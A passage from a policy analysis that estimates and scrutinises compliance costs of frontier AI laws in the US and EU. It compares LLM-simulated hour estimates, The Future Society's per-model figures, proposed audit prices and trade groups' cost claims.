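Agencies mostly relied on existing data and used professional judgment where they had none. They rarely asked the people who would fill in the forms. In 113 cases the agency had consulted the public beyond publishing the required notice, but only six of those consultations concerned the estimated hours. For its two largest information collections, however, the tax service surveyed taxpayers about the time and money they had spent.

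The GAO's review gives reason to treat the Commerce Department's AI estimate cautiously, especially since the bureau was estimating the burden of a new kind of report and had little past data. The review does not show that the estimate was wrong, because the department was not among the four agencies reviewed. The errors the GAO described went in both directions, so they do not support the trade groups' claim that the true figure must be higher.

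The budget office has since helped develop an online guide that tells agencies to include benefits as well as wages when they price people's time. But as of February 2026, Congress had not acted on the suggestion that it require agencies to consult likely respondents about every collection.

### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart (2025) tried to find a better method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published in March 2025 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to a rule and estimate the hours the company would need in the first year and in each later year. Rinehart tried this on the federal rule and on two new parts of California's privacy rules, for which economists working for the state had already estimated the hours.

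| Rule | Official estimate, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule | 333 hours | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. For the federal rule, this is true only of Claude's estimate. Grok's is 14% above the official figure, and ChatGPT's is below it. The conclusion fits the California rules better, particularly for later years. Officials expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while the lowest estimate from any of the models was 40.

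The article also gives cost totals in the billions of dollars. These cover only the privacy rules, which could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, and they appear to be ten times too high. For automated decisions, Rinehart quotes official figures of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. At his 2% discount rate, these add up to about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion over ten years, but the article gives $18 billion to $28 billion. The estimates in hours do not depend on this calculation.

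Three months later, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a similar method to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on frontier AI. The draft it described required regular outside audits, testing procedures and detailed test records kept for five years. The models' estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a developer's first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart compared the first-year burden to one full-time employee, but at 2,000 working hours a year the range is about 0.5 to 1.4 employees.

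The method has some use for listing tasks, because an official could find one they had forgotten. Grok tied its estimate to specific sections of the federal rule, and Claude included training and technical evaluation.

The hours themselves are much weaker evidence, because none of them came from observing a real company do the work. Rinehart took inspiration from a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, used language models to simulate them, and measured how well the simulations reproduced their attitudes and behavior. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on particular people, so there were no real answers to compare with theirs. Agreement among the models wouldn't show that the hours were accurate either, since the models were trained on much of the same public text and could make the same mistakes.

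Rinehart acknowledged some of this, calling the estimates "heroic" and a gut check. In the RAISE article, though, he took the wide range of answers as a sign that the law could be unpredictable in practice. The range could just as well mean that the answers were guesses. More capable models would probably read a bill more carefully, but they still couldn't determine how long a company's staff take without its time records. A fairer test would use rules whose actual burden somebody has measured, such as the tax forms covered by the tax service's surveys.

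### From hours to dollars

Hourly rates from the privacy estimates give a sense of what these hours would cost. California's economists used a rate of $56.40, the average of their rates for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. Their rate for lawyers alone was $100.61.

| Estimate for one company | Hours | At $56.40 an hour | At $100.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, official average | 333 | $19,000 | $34,000 |
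| Federal rule, lowest model estimate | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 |
| Federal rule, highest model estimate | 1,140 | $64,000 | $115,000 |
| RAISE draft, first year, lowest | 1,070 | $60,000 | $108,000 |
| RAISE draft, first year, highest | 2,810 | $158,000 | $283,000 |
| RAISE draft, later years, lowest | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 |
| RAISE draft, later years, highest | 1,600 | $90,000 | $161,000 |

Both rates are probably too low for a frontier developer, whose reports would need time from engineers and researchers as well as office staff. Experts raised the same objection to the €32 wage in the European study. Rinehart cites a market rate of $395 an hour for front-end engineers on contract. At that rate, the highest estimate for the RAISE draft would come to about $1.1 million.

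The larger problem is that reporting hours exclude most of the cost of testing, whatever wage is used. Under the federal rule, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done, but they did not have to do any. The 333 hours would cover finding those results, explaining them and having lawyers check the answers. A developer that had spent nothing on tests could comply just as one that had spent $10 million could, and it would probably need fewer hours because it had less to report.

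The estimates for the RAISE draft are harder to interpret, because that bill did require testing and Rinehart's published range does not separate it from paperwork. The totals are too small to include a thorough testing program, however. Suppose that a developer assigns five people to each of the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for 20 business days, the Code's benchmark for most evaluations (the team size is invented):

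*4 risks × 5 people × 20 days × 8 hours = 3,200 hours*

One round of tests on a single model would then take more staff time than the highest estimate for the whole first year under the RAISE draft. Computing, outside evaluators' fees and payments to participants in uplift studies would be extra costs, because a count of the developer's own working hours doesn't include them.

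## An independent estimate of the cost per model

In December 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated what developers would spend to comply with EU rules, including outside evaluators as well as their own staff. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost at roughly €0.8 million to €1.4 million per general-purpose model, depending on the model's size. This appears to be the most detailed public estimate of its kind, but it is based on a draft of the Act that never became law.

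The draft was Article 28b of the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. It would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, test their models with the involvement of independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The Future Society chose this text because it was the strictest one under consideration, so it called its result an "upper bound". The estimate includes only incremental costs, meaning the cost of work that developers were not already doing.

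### How the estimate adds up

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in a relevant Anthropic job advertisement.

*(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 3/12 ≈ €362,500*

This figure is for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society assumed that more capable models take longer to test, and increased the duration by a third for every tenfold increase in training compute. Testing a 10^26 FLOP model therefore takes 5.33 months of work and costs €644,042.

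External evaluation has three components. Outside experts work ten days a month at $3,000 a day. The developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to support them. The evaluating organisation also charges a flat €30,000 for its other costs, an amount based on what product assessments cost in other industries, from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. At the exchange rate implied by the published totals, a one-month evaluation comes to:

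*€27,600 for experts + €34,400 for the developer's staff + €30,000 flat fee ≈ €92,000*

The Future Society assumed that some models would fail the first evaluation and that all of those would pass a second. It put the chance of failure at 10% for a 10^24 model and 90% for a 10^26 model, so they would need an average of 1.1 and 1.9 evaluations. The expected cost is therefore €101,162 for the smaller model. The larger model needs a more stringent three-month evaluation, which costs about €215,900 per round, so its expected cost is €410,201.

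Documentation and the quality management system add a flat €360,000 per model. The Future Society took this amount from the Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk systems.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
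| Documentation and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | **€823,662** | **€981,281** | **€1,028,439** | **€1,414,243** |
| Assumed investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| **Published share** | **1.34%** | **0.42%** | **0.22%** | **0.07%** |

For the two middle columns, The Future Society published only percentages for internal evaluation. The amounts shown here are calculated from its durations of 4 and 4.2 months.

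The percentages depend just as much on the investment figures. For GPT-4, The Future Society assumed that OpenAI needed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million in total. It added €124 million for networking and other hardware, €2 million for energy and €41 million for staff, half of OpenAI's reported staff costs in 2022. For other model sizes, it scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to training compute and kept the staff cost the same. By its count, no private company had trained a 10^26 model, so the €1.99 billion in the last column was a projection.

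### What the estimate leaves out

The Future Society published its assumptions, so its estimate is easy to check, and some of them push it up. It used San Francisco salaries, which it said were two to three times as high as European ones. It also counted the full €330,000 cost of setting up a quality management system for every model, although a company would set one up once and reuse it. A developer with four 10^26 models would pay €5.7 million by this method, but about €4.7 million if it paid the set-up cost only once.

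Other assumptions lower the estimate. It counts salaries without payroll taxes, benefits or company shares. It also leaves out the running costs of the quality management system, which the study that produced the 2021 figure put at €71,400 a year.

The estimate also seems to allow too little time for external evaluation. Ten days a month is one expert working half-time, and even the stringent version covers only 30 expert-days per round. Suppose instead that two outside experts (an invented team size) spend 20 business days, the benchmark in the EU's Code of Practice, on each of the Code's four main risks. That is 160 expert-days, or $480,000 at The Future Society's rate. With The Future Society's other assumptions unchanged, the total for a 10^26 model would rise from €1.41 million to about €2.1 million, which is still only 0.1% of the assumed investment.

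The estimate also excludes the cost of computing for evaluations, laboratory and uplift studies, safeguards, and the security of model weights. If OpenAI had spent the equivalent of 1% of a $40 million training run on computing for the tests, that alone would have added $400,000, more than a third of the whole compliance estimate for GPT-4.

The Future Society justified part of this by pointing to what developers already did. They trained their models to avoid harmful output, for example, and had red teams, so the estimate counted only the five extra people. It therefore fits OpenAI or Anthropic better than a new company that would have to set up a red team.

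The law also changed after the estimate. The final rules for general-purpose models do not require a quality management system, though the safety framework in the Code overlaps with one in part, and the Code has no official pass-or-fail test for models. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the Code's duties on weight security, incident reporting and monitoring after release. It was fair to call the estimate an "upper bound" when comparing Article 28b with the weaker proposals of late 2023, but it is not one for the rules now in force.

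The Future Society also had an interest in a low figure. It was campaigning for binding rules while negotiators were settling the Act, and in the same document it called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter requirements for models of 10^24 FLOP. But it acknowledged that its data were weak, describing the work as preliminary and the sums as "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

### If compliance cost ten times as much

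One way to allow for the missing items is to multiply the whole estimate by ten, which is a deliberately large margin and not a forecast. A 10^26 model would then cost €14.1 million to bring into compliance, or 0.7% of the assumed investment. The share would be 2.3% for GPT-4 and 4.2% for a 10^25 model.

The conclusion does not hold for the smallest model. If compliance costs for a 10^24 FLOP model were ten times the estimate, they would come to €8.2 million, or 13.6% of the investment. (The share is 12% by The Future Society's method, which divides compliance costs by the sum of the investment and the compliance costs.) Few companies would call that negligible, and The Future Society wanted binding rules to apply at 10^24 FLOP.

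The results differ so much because compliance costs grow much more slowly than investment as models get larger. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs rise by a factor of 1.7, while the assumed investment rises by a factor of 33. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued without giving numbers that a rule that applies only above a compute threshold affects companies with large resources, so compliance should be a small fraction of their development costs. The Future Society's figures support this for a high threshold but not for a low one.

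The estimated investment in the smallest model may also be too high. Staff account for €41 million of the €61 million, because The Future Society assumed that a 10^24 model needs as many people as GPT-4. If the team cost €10 million, the investment would be about €29 million, and even the original compliance estimate would be 2.8% of that.

The laws now in force largely avoid this problem, because a model trained with 10^24 operations falls below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold for frontier models.

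But the thresholds are fixed while computing gets cheaper. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a trend in which the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. If that trend held from 2023 to 2026, the hardware for a 10^25 model would cost about €73 million instead of €192 million. The same compliance work would then take up 0.85% of the investment, twice the original share. Unless testing also gets cheaper, compliance will therefore get relatively more expensive each year for a company that only just crosses the threshold.

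### What GPT-4 cost

The €457 million for GPT-4 is what a company would have needed to buy the computers and employ the staff for a year. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, which The Future Society used for its breakdown of hardware costs, estimated about half a billion dollars in the same way. It argues that developers who rent chips usually have to commit for several years, so a rental contract is more like a mortgage on the hardware.

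Cottier and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. They amortised the hardware, which means they counted only the part of its purchase price that it lost in value during the run, and then added the cost of electricity. The chips were still worth most of their price afterwards, and OpenAI could use them to train other models or serve customers.

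Both numbers can be right, since they measure different things. The Future Society's compliance estimate for GPT-4 is about $1.1 million, and its share depends on which measure of cost it is compared with:

| Measure of GPT-4's cost | Amount | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the training hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million | 0.14% |
| Hardware, energy and a year of staff (The Future Society) | about $500 million | 0.2% |
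| Hardware amortised over the whole development (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million | 1.2% |
| Renting the hardware for the final run (*Report on Frontier Model Training*) | about $60 million | 1.9% |
| Final training run, amortised (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | 2.8% |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the training cost at "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024). That would make the share 1.1% or less, but Altman did not explain what the amount included.

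The Future Society defended the investment figure by arguing that capital is the real bottleneck. A company that cannot buy a large cluster cannot train a frontier model, and in 2023 cloud providers often had no cluster big enough to rent out. The Future Society also regarded compliance as an investment, because it improves a company's reputation and access to business customers. It ignored the remaining value of both the compliance work and the hardware.

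That treatment tends to lower the percentage. Thousands of chips retain a great deal of value, while an evaluation of one model loses much of its use once a more capable model replaces that one. Cottier and colleagues recommend purchase costs for judging barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortised costs for judging the economics of training and running models over time. By that reasoning, The Future Society's figure is useful for judging whether a company that can afford to build a frontier model can also afford to comply. It is less suitable for estimating how much compliance adds to the cost of each new model.

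The $90 million figure is probably the better of the two amortised estimates of the cost of each new model, because it includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. It still excludes the cost of research staff. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, that cost, including equity, was 29–49% of the total development cost. Including it would bring the compliance share for GPT-4 below 1.2%.

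The choice of cost measure matters more if the compliance estimate is also too low. Ten times the original estimate is about $11 million, or 12% of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost over its whole development and 28% of the cost of the final run. Neither changing the measure nor raising the estimate tenfold would alone take compliance above 3% of GPT-4's cost, but together they would make it a significant expense.

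Not every later model costs more to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that it cost "a few $10M's to train". If it cost $30 million, the compliance estimate for GPT-4 would equal 3.7% of the training cost. But according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026, which makes the same compliance work a much smaller share of that cost.

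### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of the cost per model under the EU's Code of Practice or SB 53. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the Code states only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article instead cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year afterwards, but this estimate is for a high-risk system.

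Some researchers still use the figures from 2021. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives compliance costs of up to €400,000 for "some AI systems and models" and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both numbers, and neither paper contains a new estimate. The word "models" in the 2025 paper is misleading, because the study behind the 17% left out the companies that make general-purpose models.

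The closest thing to a new estimate concerns outside audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of audit, which differ in how much access the auditor gets and how little it has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system over a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells it | $300,000–$600,000 |
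| 2 | Gathers its own evidence over several months, for instance by repeating the company's evaluations | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Monitors the whole company continuously, with enough access to detect most or all deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the third very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible, so the prices for those two levels are for services that nobody could yet buy.

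The paper gives the numbers "with very high uncertainty" and does not show how they were reached. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know what such work costs. However, evaluators may also benefit if companies come to expect higher prices. According to the paper, its contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

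A first-level audit costs considerably more than one round of The Future Society's external evaluation. The stringent three-month version of that evaluation costs about $235,000 per round, of which $123,000 goes to outsiders and the rest to the developer's own staff. The cheapest first-level audit costs more than twice that $123,000 outside fee. However, The Future Society expected a 10^26 model to need almost two rounds, which brings the evaluation's total to about $446,000, in the middle of the range for first-level audits.

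Replacing the external evaluation with a $1 million audit would raise the total for a 10^26 model from €1.41 million to about €1.9 million, or 0.1% of the assumed investment. For a 10^24 model, the same change would double the total to 2.7% of the assumed investment. A yearly audit of $5 million, used here as an example of "several million", would raise the total for a 10^26 model to about €5.6 million, or 0.3%, if the company released only one model that year. All of these totals are below those in the tenfold case.

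The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose go beyond what either law requires, because auditors would also examine how a company protects its information and makes safety decisions. The audit prices therefore suggest what more thorough outside scrutiny might cost, rather than the cost of either law.

The auditor's bill is only part of the expense. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines outside reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. It gives no prices but lists where the money would go. Managers have to negotiate the terms, staff have to sit for interviews, and lawyers may have to oversee which documents the reviewer sees. The review takes longer if the information is scattered across several teams.

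Brundage and colleagues do not say whether their prices include this internal work. If the prices exclude it, the full cost could be much higher. In The Future Society's three-month evaluation, the developer's own staff cost €103,000, almost as much as the €113,000 paid to outsiders.

Homewood and colleagues suggest some ways to save money, such as appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and fixing problems through an internal review first. But they warn that the review may be too expensive for smaller companies, and some costs stay the same however narrow it is.

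## What companies and trade associations say compliance costs

Most of the letters and articles that companies and trade associations have published against frontier AI laws give no cost figure, even though developers know what their own testing and legal work costs and could settle questions that outside estimates leave open. The companies and associations argue instead that lawyers and auditors are expensive, that liability will discourage development, that startups will suffer, or that rules from different states will accumulate. Many of the letters and articles concern bills that never became law, or describe harm to firms that the bill would not have covered.

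### The few figures

The only dollar estimate from a company executive for a rule on frontier models comes from Peko Wan, who put the cost of the proposed federal reporting rule at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. PYMNTS published the estimate without explaining how it was calculated. At a lawyer's rate of $100.61 an hour, that money would buy about 5,700 to 8,100 hours of work, or three to four full-time employees, compared with the official average of 333 hours.

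The rule would have applied to few, if any, of the small businesses Wan had in mind. Pundi X presumably would not have had to report either, so Wan was not describing costs the company expected to pay. Wan also thought the rule could make companies more competitive by building trust in AI.

Much larger numbers appear in an article on differing state AI laws by Crenshaw and Richards (2025) for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce:

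| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 jobs lost | Colorado's 2024 AI law applied to the whole country | An economic model in which small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17% |
| 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP lost by 2030 | The same law, applied to the whole country | A research group's projection that productivity in Colorado would fall by 1% |
| Nearly $16,000 a year per small business | California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions | Not explained |

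None of these is a cost of frontier AI rules. Colorado's law was about discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and housing, and it put duties on both developers and the businesses that use these systems. The highest estimate is a worst case ("up to") that depends on the assumed fall in productivity. The law has also changed since. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* includes Colorado among the states where federal pressure led to weaker or narrower rules. Crenshaw and Richards also criticise a New York bill that "aims to hamper AI investment", so a reader could easily assume that the job losses include the effects of frontier laws. People have misused the €31 billion claim about the EU AI Act in a similar way.

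### The campaign against SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. By that summer, the bill would have required developers to evaluate a model's safety before release, keep the ability to shut down models in their possession, and hire an outside auditor. Wiener amended the bill several times, so some objections to the March text no longer applied to the August text.

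In March, Chamber of Progress (2024) told a Senate committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". The trade association's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, argued that new developers would need "substantial upfront investment in compliance and monitoring infrastructure" before they knew whether their products were viable. The point about timing is reasonable, since a startup pays for compliance before it has any revenue. But the page addressed an early version of the bill, which Wiener later limited to models that cost at least $100 million to train or that a company had fine-tuned with a very large amount of computing power.

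Several opponents kept describing harm to small firms after that change, though few of those firms could have spent $100 million on one model. In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator and more than 140 technology companies, including some in healthcare and finance, published a letter objecting to the burden on businesses, the threshold, the shutdown requirement and the vague wording, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned in August of an "outsized impact" on small teams.

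A better objection to the new threshold, raised in a coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), was that the cost of a training run is not always clear. Estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what they include. A company near the threshold might have had to pay accountants and lawyers to find out whether the bill applied. SB 53 avoids this problem by using computing power and revenue rather than training cost.

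The most detailed exchange was between Wiener and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later that early-stage startups routinely exceeded the $100 million threshold, citing the many that had raised well over that amount from investors. But that money has to pay for everything a company does, while the bill counted the training cost of a single model.

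Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that the bill covered fine-tuned versions of large models, regardless of cost, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm said that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded this level. None of these is a fine-tuned version of a covered model, and GPT-4 probably fell short of the threshold, since its entire training took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations.

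The firm's claims about the future were better supported. The computing used for training was growing about fourfold a year, so more companies would have reached the computing threshold, and a state agency could have changed that threshold starting in 2027. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill's wording on modified copies, which set no threshold, would apply to anyone who altered a covered model. Wiener maintained that such firms had no obligations.

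The letter is more useful for its list of cost items:

- outside lawyers, because startups have no large legal departments of their own and executives would have had to certify risks under penalty of perjury;
- a third-party auditor;
- a written safety protocol with detailed testing procedures, and a yearly review of it;
- cybersecurity protections;
- extra work for companies and auditors because the field has no standard measures of AI safety.

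The firm did not estimate what any of these would cost. The auditor's fee is the easiest to work out. Brundage and colleagues later put the price of a basic frontier audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which would have added at most 0.6% to the cost of a $100 million model.

Google and Meta, unlike most of the startups, would probably have had to comply with the bill. Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Both companies already tested their models and could have estimated the extra work, but the statements The Markup quoted contain no estimate.

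By September 2024, the main objections to SB 1047 concerned legal risk more than paperwork. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees", "untenable liability risks", shutdown requirements and a duty to check customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, the law now in force, contains none of those provisions and requires no auditor, so cost claims about SB 1047 are of little use for estimating what SB 53 costs.

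### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 met less resistance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest substantial changes. To answer opponents, the Legislature had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the yearly audit.

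The remaining objections were mostly about uncertainty. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to California's 1970 environmental review law, which looked simple at first but led to long court battles over construction. The comparison illustrates how costs can grow after a law passes, but it is imperfect because only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties, so rivals and neighbours cannot use them to sue a developer.

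Opponents also disagreed about who should bear the cost. Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047 would cover startups. CCIA objected in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that SB 53 focused on large developers, although small ones could build equally risky models. Extending the duties to small developers would raise compliance costs for the firms that other opponents wanted to protect.

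Engine, a group that speaks for startups, gave the most measured assessment. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), it expected SB 53 to add "cost and uncertainty", but less than SB 1047 would have. Even this may overstate the paperwork, because Engine thought developers would have to share their safety plans every three months, but the quarterly summaries SB 53 requires cover only internal use of their models.

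New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. Chamber of Progress, CCIA, Engine and six other signatories opposed an early version that required annual independent audits. In a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they warned of barriers for "upstart model developers" and cited the more than 2,000 AI startups in New York. The bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, which would have excluded nearly all of those startups.

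New York's Legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. In October 2025, CCIA still objected to penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations and to a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days. New York later brought its law closer to California's, so CCIA's comparison does not describe the final version.

### Europe's code and its signatories

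Objections to the EU's Code of Practice have also not included cost estimates. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's warning, quoted by ITPro, that startups could be "regulated out of existence" dates from November 2023, so it was about a draft of the Act rather than the Code.

CCIA argued against audits in New York by saying that the Code lets developers in Europe choose internal assessments instead of external ones. This overstates the choice, because signatories can skip external evaluation of a model with systemic risk only under the Code's two exceptions.

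In the August 2025 press release *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, the two sponsors of the RAISE Act noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the Code (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). They said this proved that similar rules in New York were feasible.

The signatures are good evidence that large developers considered the Code workable, but weaker evidence that it is cheap, because a company that refused to sign would still have had the underlying duties. Most of the "dozens" of signatories probably did not face the expensive duties, since the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers to have models with systemic risk.

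### What "we already do this" proves

Albergotti reports that Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and other AI companies already did. Wiener had made the same argument for SB 1047, which required safety tests that the large labs had publicly promised to perform. The California Chamber of Commerce also cited existing practice in its *Floor Alert* (2024) opposing SB 1047, noting that many of its members had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House.

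Supporters concluded that the law would be easy to follow because companies already did the work it required, and opponents concluded for the same reason that it was unnecessary. If companies do already do this work, both sides have to accept that the law adds little cost. Opponents can still object to the legal risk, or to companies losing the freedom to change course, but not to the full price of the testing.

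None of this shows that the total cost is low, and a new competitor without an evaluation team would have to pay most of it. Anthropic's position fits its commercial interest, because a law that matches its own practice costs it little and requires its rivals to adopt the same practice. Its statement may still be true of companies like Anthropic.

It also describes only one point in time. Wiener wanted a law because voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". Anthropic likewise warned that without transparency rules, companies might have reasons to put growth ahead of safety. If companies weakened their voluntary commitments, the incremental cost of complying with the same law would rise.

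In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a joint commitment that points towards self-regulation of frontier AI (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). If the companies keep to it, they will already be doing more of the work that state laws require, so those laws will add less to their costs.

### Several states, similar documents

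Trade groups often argue that the main burden comes from many states regulating at once. CCIA warned of a "medley of compliance burdens", and Crenshaw and Richards cited more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. However, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted only 219 that became law that year, about a fifth of the total. Those laws covered all kinds of AI, and only a handful of bills each session concern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

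For frontier developers, the relevant laws are in California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought state frontier bills could either create the feared patchwork or lay the groundwork for a common standard. So far the states have moved towards a common standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms" in the three laws. OpenAI, which had warned against SB 53, has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

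The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Although the institute is a free-market think tank that had earlier published Rinehart's high estimates of compliance hours, Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology.

Complying with several similar laws costs much less than the sum of what each would cost alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety framework takes 1,000 hours to write and each additional state adds 100 hours of legal checks and filing. Complying in three states would then take 1,200 hours, but adding up a separate estimate for each state would give 3,000.

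Crenshaw and Richards also say that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind companies that operate nationwide. For a frontier developer, the strictest law therefore matters more than the number of laws. The strictest is currently probably Illinois's, which will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At the price Brundage and colleagues give for a basic audit, this requirement could easily cost more than all the extra paperwork of complying with three states' laws instead of one.

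California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for staff, with monthly updates, so a developer that complies there should have little to add in Illinois. The law firm also lists both requirements among the ways Illinois goes beyond California.

Federal rules could reduce the overlap further. All three laws let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would turn much of the state regime into federal law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange developers' confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use, which might eventually spare companies some duplicate filings.

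The laws may not stay so similar. In November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If only California adopted these rules, the patchwork argument would still be weak, because developers could follow them everywhere. It would be much stronger if two states required different tests for the same risk, or audits under incompatible standards.

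### Open models and firms that build on others' models

Opponents also stress costs to firms with few or no duties of their own. One concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that many proposals assume one company controls how people use its product, which is often not true of open development. If a law holds developers responsible for what others do with an open-weight model, spending more on monitoring is not enough to comply, because the developers cannot see or shut down the copies.

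Y Combinator's letter called SB 1047's shutdown requirement a potential "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener then amended the bill to clarify that the requirement ended once a model had left the developer's possession. CCIA similarly predicted that the 2025 RAISE bill, which required safeguards against risks from third parties' use of a model, would force many open projects to close or leave New York.

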